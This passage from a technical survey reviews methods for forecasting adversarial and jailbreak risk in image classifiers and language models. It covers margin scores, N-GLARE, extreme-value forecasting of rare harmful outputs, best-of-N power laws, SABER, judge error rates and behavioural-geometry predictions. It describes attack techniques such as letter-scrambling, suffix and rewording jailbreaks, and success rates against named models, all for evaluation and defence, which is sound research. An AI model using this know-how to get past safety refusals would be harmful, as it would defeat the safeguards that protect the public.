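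This answers the objection only if the evaluator knows which step hides the slopes. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it. If training has caused unnoticed masking, a high score could mean that the model is robust or that its slopes are hidden. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a separate measure of masking, which could reveal such masking without a specially designed attack for each model. Goodfellow's broader point, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", holds even without masking, as the Inception-v3 results show.

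### Ranking inputs by logit margin

The logit margin can be computed with a single run of the network. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, worked out when it can replace the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. They call a model margin-consistent if the two margins rank all inputs in the same order.

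Suppose an attacker needs to change a photograph of a cat by 2 brightness levels, one of a dog by 5 and one of a horse by 9. If their logit margins are 1, 3 and 4, the order is the same, and an operator who flags every margin up to 3 catches the two photographs attackable within 6 levels and leaves out the horse. A suitable cut-off exists for any other number of levels too, so consistency is sufficient. If the dog's margin is instead 4 and the horse's is 3, any cut-off that flags the dog also flags the horse, so none works for 6 levels. Whenever a pair is in the wrong order, every cut-off fails at some distance, so consistency is also necessary.

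Real models are only partly consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured their consistency with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of images that the two margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.75 means that the margins agree on the order of about 87% of pairs. They estimated the input margins with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and checked the results against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The two methods differed on the share of images that withstood changes of 8 levels by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

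The tests covered 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained to resist attacks. For 17 of the CIFAR-10 models τ was between 0.68 and 0.82, and for the CIFAR-100 models it was between 0.74 and 0.85. On these 30 models, a cut-off set to catch 95% of the images attackable within 8 levels would also flag between 12% and 33% of the images that were not. That is accurate enough to choose which inputs to check with a slower method, but not to declare the rest safe.

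On the other two CIFAR-10 models, τ was only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same procedure would flag more than 80% of the images that were not attackable. One of these models had misleading margins even though its accuracy under attack was the third highest of the 19. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that logit margins work when a network's internal representation roughly preserves distances between inputs. Limiting the network's slope is not enough, because an image far from the decision boundary could still have a small logit margin.

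For the two failures, they trained a small network to predict the input margin from the model's internal representation of an image. They used 5,000 images whose margins they had measured by attack, keeping 1,000 of them for validation. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 on one model and from 0.43 to 0.62 on the other. The share of images wrongly flagged fell from 83% to 51% on the first and from 83% to 33% on the second. However, this approach requires thousands of attacks up front. Even with an ordinary logit margin, an operator has to attack some images to find out whether the model is margin-consistent.

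These results are for ordinary test images. An attacker who has already altered an image could keep altering it after the model's decision changes, until the wrong answer has a large margin. The results also don't carry over to models without special training, because nearly every image may be attackable within 8 levels, which leaves little to rank.

Another check that needs little compute is to alter an image slightly and see whether its label changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, for any classifier, if the label changes, the logit margin was at most √2 times the distance that the class scores moved. If the label stays the same, the check shows only that the changes tried were too small or in the wrong direction.

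### Predicting which inputs are vulnerable on an unseen model

Some inputs might be easy to attack on almost any model. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, call an image attackable if a very small change can alter its classification, and robust if only a much larger change can. They attacked three image classifiers and trained a small detector on each one's internal representation of the images. They then used the average of the three detectors' outputs as the prediction for a fourth classifier of a different design. They repeated the experiment with text classifiers in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

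The table gives results for inputs that were attackable on all four classifiers. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that are attackable with the share of attackable inputs that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. For comparison, the table includes the better of two simple methods that flag the inputs classifiers are least confident about.

| Data | Known attack: detector | Known attack: confidence | New attack: detector | New attack: confidence |
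|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Tweets | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Only figures for the same data and attack are comparable, because Raina and Gales changed the definition of "attackable" for the new attacks. For images, the detector still worked on the new attack, but it was hardly better than confidence at finding attackable images. It had a larger advantage in finding robust ones. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.57 with the known attack, compared with 0.07 for confidence, and 0.23 with the new attack, compared with 0.01 for confidence.

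For text, the detector did much better than confidence on the known attack but no better on the new one. The scores in the last two columns are nearly identical, as one would expect if neither method could do better than flagging every text.

Image attacks mostly search for the same thing, a small change in pixel values that crosses the nearest decision boundary, so different attacks tend to rank images similarly. Raina and Gales ranked images by the change each attack needed. The rankings from five other attacks each had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the ranking from the attack used for training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For text, the correlation between the rankings from the known attack and the new one was below 0.2.

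Each text attack has its own rules about which edits count as small. TextFooler, the known attack, replaces words with others of similar meaning, while BAE, the new one, uses a language model to find words that would fit. In a review that calls a film "dull", TextFooler might try "boring", and BAE might try "long". One of these may fool the classifier when the other doesn't, so a review that is easy to attack under one set of rules can be hard to attack under the other. Against one classifier of film reviews, four attacks each succeeded on between 64% and 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly. For 96% of those reviews, at least one of the four attacks succeeded.

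A score for text therefore has to specify which edits the attacker may make. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) subtracts from the margin an estimate of the largest reduction that paraphrasing within a fixed budget could cause.

In the image detector's main test, the new attack took only eight steps and the target was an ordinary classifier, so it is unclear how the detector would do against stronger attacks or on models trained to resist them. The detector also never examines the target model, so it makes the same predictions for every target and cannot indicate which of two models is safer. Its F1 was below 0.02 for images that were attackable on the new classifier but on none of the other three.

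### Ranking whole models

How well a score ranks a model's inputs is a poor guide to how robust the model is overall. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Ngnawé and colleagues tested had almost the same rank correlation (τ = 0.75 and 0.74), but one classified 37% of images correctly under attack and the other 67%.

*RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole classifier by how it groups ordinary test images. It represents each image by a list of numbers taken from near the network's output, then measures the average distance from an image to the centre of its predicted class and the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is the second distance minus the first, divided by the larger of the two. If the class centres are on average 10 units from their common centre and the images are on average 4 units from their own class centres, the score is 0.6. Tight,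 well-separated groups are supposed to mean that an attacker must move an image further to change its predicted class.

On each of five image datasets, the score ranked six or seven classifiers in the same order as their accuracy under attack. Computing the score took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a standard attack. Models trained to resist attacks nearly always scored higher than models of the same design trained ordinarily.

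This result is not very impressive because the attacks were too short to be strong. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack was allowed to change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value by at most 0.025 from its starting point.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the average robustness score of a large collection of image models fell from 0.2 to 0.04 when AutoAttack replaced a weaker attack. The models' rankings under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.64. A score computed without attacking the models may therefore match their ranking under a weak attack but not under a strong one.

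Grouping also may not measure robustness. If training continues long enough, a network's representations of all the images in a class can converge almost to a single point, which is called neural collapse. The distance within classes then approaches zero and the score approaches 1, even if a small change to a photograph can still move it from one group to another.

### Scores for language models

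Language models are harder to score because they have no single decision whose margin could be measured. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They feed the model stored conversations and record its hidden states just before each reply, without letting it write any replies. The conversations include harmless ones, jailbreaks, the same jailbreaks with refusals in place of the model's replies, and ones that repeat the harmful request without disguise.

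The harmless conversations define a region of normal activity. Lin and colleagues measure the direction in which each conversation's hidden states move relative to that region, then compare the directions across the four kinds of conversation. A model scores higher if jailbreaks look different from harmless conversations, relative to how different the undisguised requests look. It also scores higher if jailbreaks remain distinguishable from refusals throughout the conversation.

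They compared this score with the results of 21 jailbreak tests on more than 40 models. The two rankings agreed closely within selected groups of models and somewhat less closely across larger groups. Computing the score cost less than 1% as much as running the tests. However, models with similar test results can have very different scores. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct average about 83 and 87 out of 100 across the 21 tests, where higher is safer. Their scores, calculated from the two published components, are 1.08 and 0.16, which would make Llama 2 13B Chat seem far safer.

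The ranking also depends on which stored jailbreaks N-GLARE uses. When Lin and colleagues switched between four collections, the average τ between the resulting rankings was 0.54, so about 23% of model pairs switched order. N-GLARE does not generate text, but it still needs examples of attacks, and new kinds of jailbreak could reorder the models again. Lin and colleagues do not describe setting any models aside for a final test. An average over 21 tests is also a lenient standard, because an attacker can choose whichever method works best. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored only 21 out of 100 on its worst test.

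N-GLARE may be more useful for tracking one model through training. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to be safer, the score changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, typically about four training steps earlier. It had no comparable lead over changes in the rate of unsafe answers, which developers would most want to be warned about.

All of this requires access to the model's hidden states. Someone who can only query a model needs a different approach. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses the model's answers to a small set of prompts.

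Researchers can also use hidden states to rank prompts for a single model. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a jailbreak prompt would succeed. The experimenters trained the probes on nine of ten kinds of jailbreak and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The main exception was a model without safety training. Like the detectors for text classifiers, the probes generalized poorly to unfamiliar attacks, probably because different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

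## Extrapolating from small attack trials to large numbers of attempts

A developer might try a few hundred attack prompts on a model that will receive millions of prompts after release. A prompt that works once in 100,000 tries will almost certainly fail in such a test, but attackers may eventually succeed with it. To forecast these later successes, researchers look for a pattern in the results of a small trial and extend it to larger numbers of attempts. Unlike the scores in the previous section, this method always requires real attacks, but far fewer than the forecast covers.

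### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* on elicitation probabilities, the chance that each prompt produces a given behavior. Suppose an AI homework tutor refuses two prompts that ask for an essay. Despite both refusals, it might write the essay once in 50 answers to the first prompt and once in a million answers to the second. Measuring these probabilities shows how close each failed prompt came to working.

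If the behaviour of concern is producing one particular sentence, calculating its probability takes little computation and doesn't require sampling any answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They keep the ten highest-scoring test prompts and work out how rare a score that high was for each, for example one prompt in 100 or one in 1,000. The ten points should lie close to a straight line when the score is plotted against the logarithm of that rarity. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the top prompt in 10,000 or 100,000.

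The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also relies on. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of prompts above a given score shrinks by a constant factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount. They chose it partly by analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

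Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, −ln p is 13.8 at the top 1% and 9.2 at the top 0.1%. A straight line on the graph means that each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 9.2/13.8, or two thirds.

| Rarity of the prompt | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
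| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The best of the 1,000 test prompts works about once in 10,000 tries, but the best of 100,000 similar prompts should work about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues make three forecasts from the same line. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among a given number of prompts. In this example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which is about one in 2.6 million for a threshold of 10%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one success if the model answers each prompt once. For 100,000 prompts, it is about 10%, much higher than the worst-query risk because many weaker prompts each add a small chance.

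### How accurate the tail forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each prompt was to make a Claude model produce a specific sentence containing harmful information. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

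Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all the test prompts follow a bell curve, so it depends on typical prompts as well as extreme ones. They measured the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | wrong by a factor of about 50 | about 230 |
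| Behaviour frequency | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | about 20 | about 330 |

The behaviour frequencies are based on the probability of a single revealing keyword, because whole sentences were too improbable to cross any useful threshold. The log-normal fit did especially badly on these frequencies, because a moderate underestimate of how dangerous the top prompts are leads to an enormous underestimate of how many prompts cross the threshold.

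The Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some error is unavoidable because the most dangerous prompt in any set depends partly on chance. But a developer who sees only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

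The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk.

Increasing the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000 cut the method's average error from a factor of about 100 to about 20, while the log-normal fit hardly improved. With only 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which may not be extreme enough for the straight line to hold.

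The probability of one specific sentence is a poor measure of whether a jailbreak will work, because a model can give the same harmful information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a revealing keyword anywhere. The worst-query forecasts were then wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Forecasts of whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. The error was smaller partly because these probabilities were much larger, which left less room to miss by a large factor. A prompt that never succeeds in 100 answers has an estimated probability of zero, for which the score is undefined, so the researchers drew 500 answers per prompt where fewer than ten prompts had succeeded.

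Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts or an expensive model writing fewer would find the most dangerous prompt. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

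### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is impractical for a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million answers. Wu and Hilton had already studied such cases in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which Jones and colleagues describe as the closest work to their own. They tested how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token, using three very small language models with one, two and four layers. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

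One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model produces the output only when two unusual words appear together, and each word appears independently in one input in 1,000. The true probability is one in a million. If an experimenter instead makes each word appear independently in half of the inputs, a quarter of the inputs will trigger the output. Each of these inputs is 250,000 times as common as it would be naturally, so it counts as only 1/250,000 of a success. The estimated probability is therefore a quarter of 1/250,000, or one in a million, which matches the true probability.

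The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate how likely the output is without finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton's best version records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, for many ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The estimate may be biased because the calculation treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

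Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling fails if the search for triggering inputs fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

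Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined how these methods fail in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which are unavailable when testing a real system. Parulekar and Liu propose moving towards the rare output in stages. If a simulated internal state has a 10% chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the earlier ones, its chance of passing all six is one in a million. The method can estimate that probability without having to find anything rarer than one in ten at any stage.

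The ranking of the methods depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high. When the two errors were penalised about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Recombination could do better than their method if underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

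All of this work concerns tiny models, inputs of independently chosen tokens, and single-token outputs. It is unclear whether the methods would scale to jailbreaks, which involve long answers to coherent prompts.

### Why success grows as a power law

Many attackers have a particular request in mind and keep trying until it works. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to explain a regularity that Hughes and colleagues had found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). Hughes and colleagues made many randomly varied attempts at each of a set of harmful requests. For most models, ASR@N followed a power law,

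−ln(ASR@N) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for a given model and type of attack. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts −ln(ASR@N) to a tenth, so an ASR of 37% at ten attempts would grow to about 90% at 1,000.

This growth is slower than expected, because the chance that every attempt on a request fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that it does for individual requests, including on models whose overall success rate follows a power law.

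This happens because requests differ greatly in difficulty. After N attempts at each request, those still unbroken mostly have a chance of success below about 1/N per attempt, so further growth in the success rate depends on how many requests have chances that small. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unbroken share falls as a power law with exponent b when the share of requests with a per-attempt chance below x is proportional to xᵇ for small x. They also proved the converse under mild conditions. If b is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of unbroken requests to about 40% of what it was.

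This also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, with the attacks' success rate rising faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no requests with a near-zero chance of success to slow the growth.

A forecaster therefore needs to know about the requests that a small trial reveals least about. If a request fails 100 times, its chance of success per attempt might be 0.5%, 0.001% or zero. But the number of such requests shows roughly how many have chances between zero and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution of chances that matches this number, then calculate how the success rate should grow with more attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent b, their estimate of b had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line directly to the observed success rates.

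### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to jailbreaks with a method called SABER. They assume that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. For chances near zero, α plays the same role as b in the power law.

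The forecaster makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The forecast for N attempts is then

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose attacks have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, (n/N)^α is 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. About 40% of the requests that were unbroken after 100 attempts should therefore still be unbroken. That is 16% of all requests, which gives an ASR of about 84%.

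By this formula, a larger α means faster growth, although the paper states the reverse in one sentence. With α at 0.8, the forecast would be 94%. The difference is even clearer in the number of attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests. With the same 60% success rate at 100 attempts, the attacker needs about 18,000 attempts if α is 0.4 and about 1,300 if it is 0.8.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. One attack randomly changed a request's letters, one used a trained model (ADV-LLM) to add text to the end of the request, and one used another trained model (Jailbreak-R1) to reword it. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran 10,000 attempts per request, then drew 100 of these at random and used them to forecast ASR@1000. They compared SABER with a naive method that treats each request's observed success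 rate as its true chance of success.

SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The table gives the results for one of the two judges.

| Attack | Model attacked | Measured ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random letter changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
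| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The naive method does badly because it assumes that any request that failed 100 times will never succeed. A request with a 0.1% chance of succeeding per attempt has a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

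The average error understates how hard the task is because in six of the 12 combinations the measured rate was above 97%, and forecasting is easy when attacks eventually succeed on nearly every request. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points, compared with 17.3 for the naive method. SABER's worst forecast was 6 points too low. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but do not explain it.

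Comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random letter changes at one attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted values of α, 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes, are consistent with this reversal. ADV-LLM succeeded quickly on some requests and made little progress on the rest.

Smaller trials can still be useful. Feng and colleagues tested different ways of dividing about 800 attempts among requests. Forecasts were off by an average of 3.0 points with 80 requests and ten attempts each, about 3.4 points with 159 requests and five attempts each, and 3.5 points with 40 requests and 20 attempts each. In one combination, ten attempts per request were enough to forecast ASR@50 to within 0.3 points.

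Such accuracy is partly luck, so a forecast needs a margin of error. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, calculate confidence intervals for this kind of extrapolation. They tested their method on maths and science questions, where success means a correct answer, and not on attacks. With 30 questions and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals for performance over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide and contained the reference value for all 20 models tested. Intervals that wide might not help a developer choose between two models. Tironi and colleagues also recommend extrapolating only beyond the number of attempts already made, because direct counting is more accurate up to that number.

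### When the pattern does not continue

Each of these forecasts assumes that later attacks come from the same source as the trial attacks. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β are specific to a set of requests, an attack, a model and a judge, and may change if any of these changes. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but never their source. The gap between the fixed templates and the searching attacker on Claude Fable 5 showed that a change of source can make a large difference.

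The attempts on each request also have to be independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. An attacker may also run out of new ideas, or the developer may block the account after repeated failures. In these cases the true success rate will grow more slowly than forecast. It may grow faster if the attacker learns from each failure (see the section on adaptive attackers). Feng and colleagues could not have detected these problems in their test, because they drew both the trial and the result it was meant to predict from one pool of similar attempts.

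The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to extrapolate. A Beta distribution that matches the measured success rates at one and ten attempts gives about 85% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%, a large error for only a tenfold extrapolation. SABER might have done better because it uses the counts for individual targets, which contain more information than two averages.

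The Beta distribution may be the wrong shape. In Feng and colleagues' statistical checks, it fit acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that it failed when some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and others hardly ever did. Their curve didn't match even the results they had fitted it to. One possible remedy is to combine up to four Beta distributions, as Tironi and colleagues do, and let the data determine how many are needed. A mixture can have one peak for easy requests and another for hard ones.

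A Beta distribution is flexible near zero, but it still gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% eventually, even if some requests are unbreakable. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests has no chance of success. If that share is 10% in the earlier example, with α still at 0.4, the forecast falls from 84% to 78% for 1,000 attempts and from 97% to 88% for 100,000. Both versions may fit a trial of 100 attempts about equally well, but their forecasts diverge as the number of attempts grows.

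### Judge errors over many attempts

Even a small error rate in the judge can greatly inflate a forecast for large numbers of attempts, because a target counts as broken after a single success. If a judge wrongly counts a share f of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a 1% error rate, which over 50 attempts would make 39.5% of targets look broken even if no attack worked. With a 0.5% error rate, more than 99% of targets would look broken after 1,000 attempts.

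| Attempts on each target | Targets that falsely look broken if f = 0.5% | If f = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 4.9% |

Real judges do not make independent errors. A judge may misread one kind of answer every time and rarely make mistakes on others, which would concentrate the false successes on fewer targets. The formula therefore illustrates a possible problem but does not estimate its size for any particular judge.

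Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. They gave Llama 2 7B 50 undisguised harmful requests. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and a language model following written criteria on 50%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the true rate at about 42%, so repeated attempts did expose a real weakness, but the most lenient judge reported more than twice that rate.

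False successes also distort the fitted curve. If the judge mistakes 0.5% of failures for successes, even an unbreakable request appears to succeed about once in 200 attempts. Nearly unbreakable requests, which should slow the forecast's growth, then look easier to break than they are, and the forecast climbs quickly towards 100%. A judge that misses half of the real successes has the opposite effect, making an attacker seem to need about twice as many attempts.

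SABER treats the judge as part of the process it models, so it forecasts the success rate measured by the judge, not the attack's true success rate. For random letter changes on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues' two judges gave fitted α values of 0.81 and 0.54, and measured success rates of 98% and 88% at 1,000 attempts. SABER forecast both rates to within about one percentage point, although at most one of them can be the true rate.

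Few evaluators could show that a judge is accurate enough for 1,000 attempts. To wrongly count no more than about 5% of unbroken targets as broken, the judge could mark no more than about one in 20,000 failed attempts as a success. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would mean checking some 60,000 failed attempts without finding a mistake. Having people check the answers that the judge flags takes much less work. Even with a 0.5% error rate, an unbroken target produces only about five false successes in 1,000 attempts, and a target counts as broken as soon as people confirm one flagged answer as a real success. This check removes false successes but doesn't recover real successes that the judge missed.

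## Predicting a model's weakness from other models and other attacks

Developers can sometimes predict how well a new model will resist attacks from existing test results. If models that behave alike tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, results for older models are evidence about a new one. If different attacks exploit the same weaknesses, results for a few attacks are evidence about untried ones.

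### Placing a new model among tested ones

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a new model's ASR by finding which tested models it resembles. The method requires only the models' answers, so it works with black-box access.

They put the same small set of prompts to every model, including the new one. An embedding model, which is a program that represents texts as lists of numbers, converts each answer so that answers with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two models is

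D = √(average of d² over all the prompts),

where d is how far apart the two models' answers to a prompt are. If their answers are 1 unit apart on one prompt and 7 units apart on another, D is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5.

Doing this for every pair of models produces a table of distances. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then assigns each model a point, usually in eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match the table as closely as possible. Helm and colleagues call this arrangement a behavioural geometry.

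Attacks tend to have similar success rates against models that are close together on the map, so a new model's neighbours can be used to forecast its rate. In one experiment, the forecast was the average rate of the five nearest models. If their rates were 40%, 45%, 50%, 50% and 65%, the forecast would be 50%.

For the main test, Helm and colleagues collected answers to 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful requests, and used the 79 models whose answers were complete enough. They randomly split these models into 50 with known success rates and 29 whose rates they would predict, and repeated this 200 times. Each time, they drew between one and 100 prompts at random to make the map.

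One task was to pick out the most susceptible quarter of the models. Helm and colleagues scored the forecasts by average precision, which is high when the models in that quarter come near the top of the predicted ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25. With five prompts, the map scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting how many of the five worked on the new model. A weighted combination of the map and the count scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50.

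The map contributed little to that 0.94. On its own it scored 0.87 with 50 prompts, and the combination gave 84% of the weight to the direct count. Adding the map to the count reduced the average error in the predicted ASR by about five percentage points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50. Results from other models are therefore useful mainly to someone who can run only a handful of prompts.

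Few people are in that position with attacks this cheap. Helm and colleagues spent about $1,000 on some 1.5 million prompts in a related experiment. At that price, running all 2,622 prompts would cost about two dollars per model. The savings would be much larger for attacks that involve long searches or human testers, but Helm and colleagues did not try to predict the results of those attacks.

### Difficult prompts, harmless prompts and system prompts

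Helm and colleagues also tested a method from educational testing, the Rasch model. It gives each prompt a difficulty, b, and each model a susceptibility, s, and assumes that the chance of success is

1/(1 + e^−(s − b)).

A prompt whose difficulty equals the model's susceptibility works half the time, and one a unit easier works 73% of the time. The method estimates the difficulties from the results for the 50 known models, then the new model's susceptibility from a few of its own results. This corrects for luck in the choice of prompts. If two out of five unusually difficult prompts work on a model, more than 40% of typical prompts would probably work on it.

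With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted ASR better than the map alone. Combining the Rasch model with the map and the direct count worked better still. With five prompts, the combination was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. The Rasch model and the map may complement each other because the Rasch model puts every model on a single scale, while the map can separate models with different weaknesses.

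The map can be made from harmless prompts. Helm and colleagues made a separate map from each of 12 categories of prompt, one of which contained harmless questions that resemble harmful ones in form or style. The harmless category predicted success rates about as well as a typical harmful one. This could help testers who are not allowed to send harmful requests. It also suggests that the map reflects how a model generally answers, which may not always reveal a weakness. If someone removes a model's safety training, the altered copy might answer harmless questions just as the original does, and a map based on those answers would place the two side by side.

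In another experiment, every system on the map was the same small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, with one of 100 system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model). Success rates ranged from 22% to 80% depending on the system prompt, so a published rate for a model may be a poor guide to a product built on it. The combined forecast had an average precision of 0.73 with ten prompts and 0.86 with 50.

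Models close together on the map also tend to benefit from the same defences. Helm and colleagues started each prompt with an example of a refused request, choosing the example that worked best on one model and then using it on others. An example chosen for the nearest model on the map cut the ASR by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for a model from the same company. With a stricter judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. However, the defence also made the models for which the examples were chosen answer fewer harmless requests, with the share falling from 73% to 41%.

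### How far the map can be trusted

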